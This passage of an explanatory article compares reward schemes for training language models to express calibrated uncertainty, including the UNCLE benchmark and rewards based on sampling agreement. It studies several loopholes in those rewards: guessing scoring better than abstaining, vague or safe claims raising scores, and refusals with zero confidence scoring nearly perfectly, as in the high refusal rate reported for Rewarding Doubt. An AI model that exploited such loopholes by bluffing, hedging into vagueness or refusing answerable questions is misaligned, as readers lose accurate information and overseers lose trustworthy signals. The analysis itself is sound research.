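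Asking more questions about each text would leave less room for filler. *From General to Targeted Rewards* (2025) describes a reward of this kind for long answers, based on the share of a list of questions that a reader model can answer correctly from the text. Leaving out a fact or stating it too vaguely lowers the score. But the reader model gives answers instead of probabilities, so a wrong guess in the text lowers the score no more than leaving the fact out, which encourages the writing model to present guesses as facts.

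Someone still has to choose the questions. The model can leave out Einstein's date of birth if no question is about it, but has to include his shoe size if there is a question about that. Band and colleagues used trivia questions as a stand-in for the decisions that people make with a model's help, and they suggest building a more representative set of questions.

### The simulated reader

The method also needs a simulated reader that interprets hedges as people do. Band and colleagues tested this with human readers on 1,008 TriviaQA questions. For the fully trained model, the calibration error was 0.116 with human readers and 0.108 with Claude as the reader.

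People and Claude agreed less closely on individual paragraphs. The confidence levels they inferred from the same paragraph had a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.89 between two people. Even 0.63 may be too high, because the researchers dropped five of the fifteen annotators for agreeing too little with Claude. Phrases such as "fairly sure" would be a harder test, since many of the model's confidence statements were percentages, which leave little room for interpretation.

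Unlike the reader in the four-answer example, the reader used in training gives no probability to answers that the text doesn't mention, so a paragraph that gives no answer leaves the correct one at 0 instead of 25%. The program replaces 0 with 0.0001, which gives a loss of 9.2, and adds a penalty of 5 because the probabilities don't add up to 1. A confident wrong answer gets only the 9.2 loss, so guessing is always better than not answering under this version of the reward.

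A similar problem arises when a model can't name the alternatives. Suppose it is 70% sure of one answer and has no idea what else the answer could be. Its loss will be 9.2 in the other 30% of cases whatever it writes, so it does best by claiming 100%. The proof that honesty is optimal doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the text can give some probability to every possible answer. The first training step probably limits the problem, since it teaches the model to list several candidates, and the results show no general return to bluffing.

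### Scoring a model's confidence in its own claims

Later researchers have used proper scoring rules to train models that state probabilities directly. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way to forecast events. It matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. Someone else writes the forecasting questions, so the model can't improve its score by choosing an easier claim.

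A model that rates its confidence in its own answer may be able to lower its loss by giving a less specific answer. If it answers "14 March 1879" with a calibrated confidence of 50%, its expected log loss is 0.69. If it answers "1879" with a calibrated confidence of 100%, the loss is 0. A proper scoring rule rewards accurate confidence in the claim the model chooses, but it also rewards choosing a safe claim, unless the judge requires the full date.

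Refusing can be safe in the same way. Yu and colleagues tested Rewarding Doubt, which applies a log score to the model's stated confidence and doesn't separately reward correct answers. After this training, a version of Mistral 7B declined to answer 34.5% of the questions in HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles. If the judge always marks a refusal as wrong, a model that refuses and states a confidence of 0 gets a nearly perfect score. Yu and colleagues don't say whether this is why the model declined so often. Another method in their comparison, RLCR, adds a reward for correct answers to the Brier score, a proper scoring rule based on squared error.

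### Matching hedges to sampling agreement

Other researchers judge hedges by whether they match the model's own uncertainty, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Yona and colleagues define the faithfulness of an answer with $n$ claims as

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - c_i|$$

where $d_i$ is the decisiveness of claim $i$, meaning how likely its wording makes it sound, and $c_i$ is the model's confidence in it, measured by how rarely its other samples contradict it.

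The short biography of Einstein has four claims with confidence levels of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If the model states all of them flatly, $F$ is 0.80. Hedging each claim to the right degree raises $F$ to 1.0 and keeps the exact date of birth. Deleting everything except the statement that he was a physicist also raises $F$ to 1.0. For a model that never hedges, the average of $F$ is its mean confidence, so a model could score well by making only safe claims.

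Comparing answers at equal levels of confidence, as Yona and colleagues did in their tests of prompts, removes most of this advantage. This works less well if nearly all of a model's claims are safe, because there are few uncertain ones to average over. Either way, the measure doesn't reward detail. It also gives a perfect score to errors that a model consistently repeats, such as Gemma's wrong birth year for Harold Urey, even though believing that year would give a reader the worst possible log score.

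Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, turned faithfulness into a training reward. The model writes a confidence score for each sentence, and the reward is higher when the scores match the agreement among its samples. Further terms reward correct answers, confidence that matches accuracy, and the right format. The model also predicts how faithful its scores are. When an answer is more faithful than the average for its group, training multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by $1 + Z$, where

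$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

and $F_{\text{actual}}$ is the share of sentences whose scores are close enough to the measured agreement. Among answers with good scores, the model therefore learns most from those where it judged itself accurately. Another model can then turn the scores into hedges.

Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested them on ten sets of questions. They revised the measure of faithfulness to remove a bias that affects models whose confidence covers only a narrow range. On the revised measure, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3 8B's from 0.54 to 0.83. Without the factor $1 + Z$, the same training gave 0.77 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen. Accuracy also rose, from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen.

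The result depended on how the training questions were chosen, though. The main experiment used the questions on which the model had rated its own hedging best and worst. When Liu and colleagues chose questions at random, Qwen's faithfulness still rose to 0.76, but its accuracy fell to 23%. A model can evidently become much more faithful while giving the reader much less correct information. They didn't measure specificity, so it isn't clear whether the wrong answers were vague.

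### A test with fixed topics

Specifying what a model has to cover can stop it from avoiding difficult claims. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 3,932 requests, each for a paragraph about a person, company, film, disease or astronomical object. Each request lists the facts to include, such as a film's running time and production designer, and the benchmark has a reference answer for each fact.

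To test which facts a model can recall, the researchers ask it a separate short question about each fact five times. A fact counts as known if at least one answer is correct. They then tell the model to write the paragraph and express uncertainty where it is unsure. Expression accuracy is the share of facts that are either known and stated correctly or unknown and marked as uncertain.

None of the ten models tested expressed uncertainty about more than 6% of the facts it didn't know. For Llama 3 8B, training on long answers with hedges raised this share from 1.1% to 40.7%, but the share of known facts that it stated correctly fell from 81.6% to 57.6%. Expression accuracy hardly changed, going from 50.7% to 51.1%. Training on a mixture of short and long answers gave the highest expression accuracy, 53.6%.

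A model can't do well on UNCLE by leaving facts out, because the judge is told to count a missing fact as wrong. But the judge is also told to accept any definite statement that doesn't contradict the reference, even if it matches only in part, so "born in the 19th century" should pass when the reference is an exact date in that century.

The published figures imply that Llama had learned about 62% of the facts. If it had stated a broad but true version of every fact, and the judge had followed its instructions, its expression accuracy would also have been about 62%, higher than after any of the training methods. It would have missed only the credit for indicating which facts it hadn't learned. Requiring the judge to mark the level of detail, as GRANOLA does, would prevent broad statements from scoring this well.

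### Rewarding agreement only among correct answers

Yu and colleagues use sampling agreement in a different way. Their reward doesn't ask the model to state its confidence at all. Instead, it trains the model so that agreement between its samples becomes a better sign that an answer is correct. If $a$ is the share of the other samples that agree with an answer, and $Q$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, the reward for agreement is

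$$r = Q\,a + (1-Q)(1-a)$$

In the example of Einstein's birthday, each of the five correct answers agrees with four of the nine others and gets 0.44. The answers that say 15 March get 0.78, and those that say 14 April get 0.89. The correct answers score lowest because they are only moderately consistent. A separate reward for correctness adds 1 to each correct answer, and the weight on the agreement term rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

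If all ten samples gave 15 March, each would get full marks from a reward for agreement alone but 0 from this reward. The same would be true if all ten gave "the 19th century" and the judge rejected that answer.

The combination still has a flaw late in training. With the weight at 1.2, an answer that no other sample shares gets a reward of 1.0 if it is correct and 1.2 if it is wrong. The reward can therefore favour a wrong answer over a correct one on questions where the samples are widely scattered.

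Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA with each part of the reward alone and with both together. Accuracy fell from 19% to about 3% with the agreement term alone, but rose to 31% with the reward for correctness alone and to 27% with both. Training with both led to lower accuracy than training for correctness alone, but much better calibration. The average calibration error over four sets of questions was 0.108 with both, compared with 0.186 after training for correctness alone and 0.173 before training.

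These experiments cover only short answers, which the judge can mark right or wrong as a whole. A biography can contain both right and wrong claims, so the reward would have to apply to each claim separately. Even then, a model could raise its average reward by leaving out claims it was unsure of, unless the reward also covered the facts a reader expected to find.
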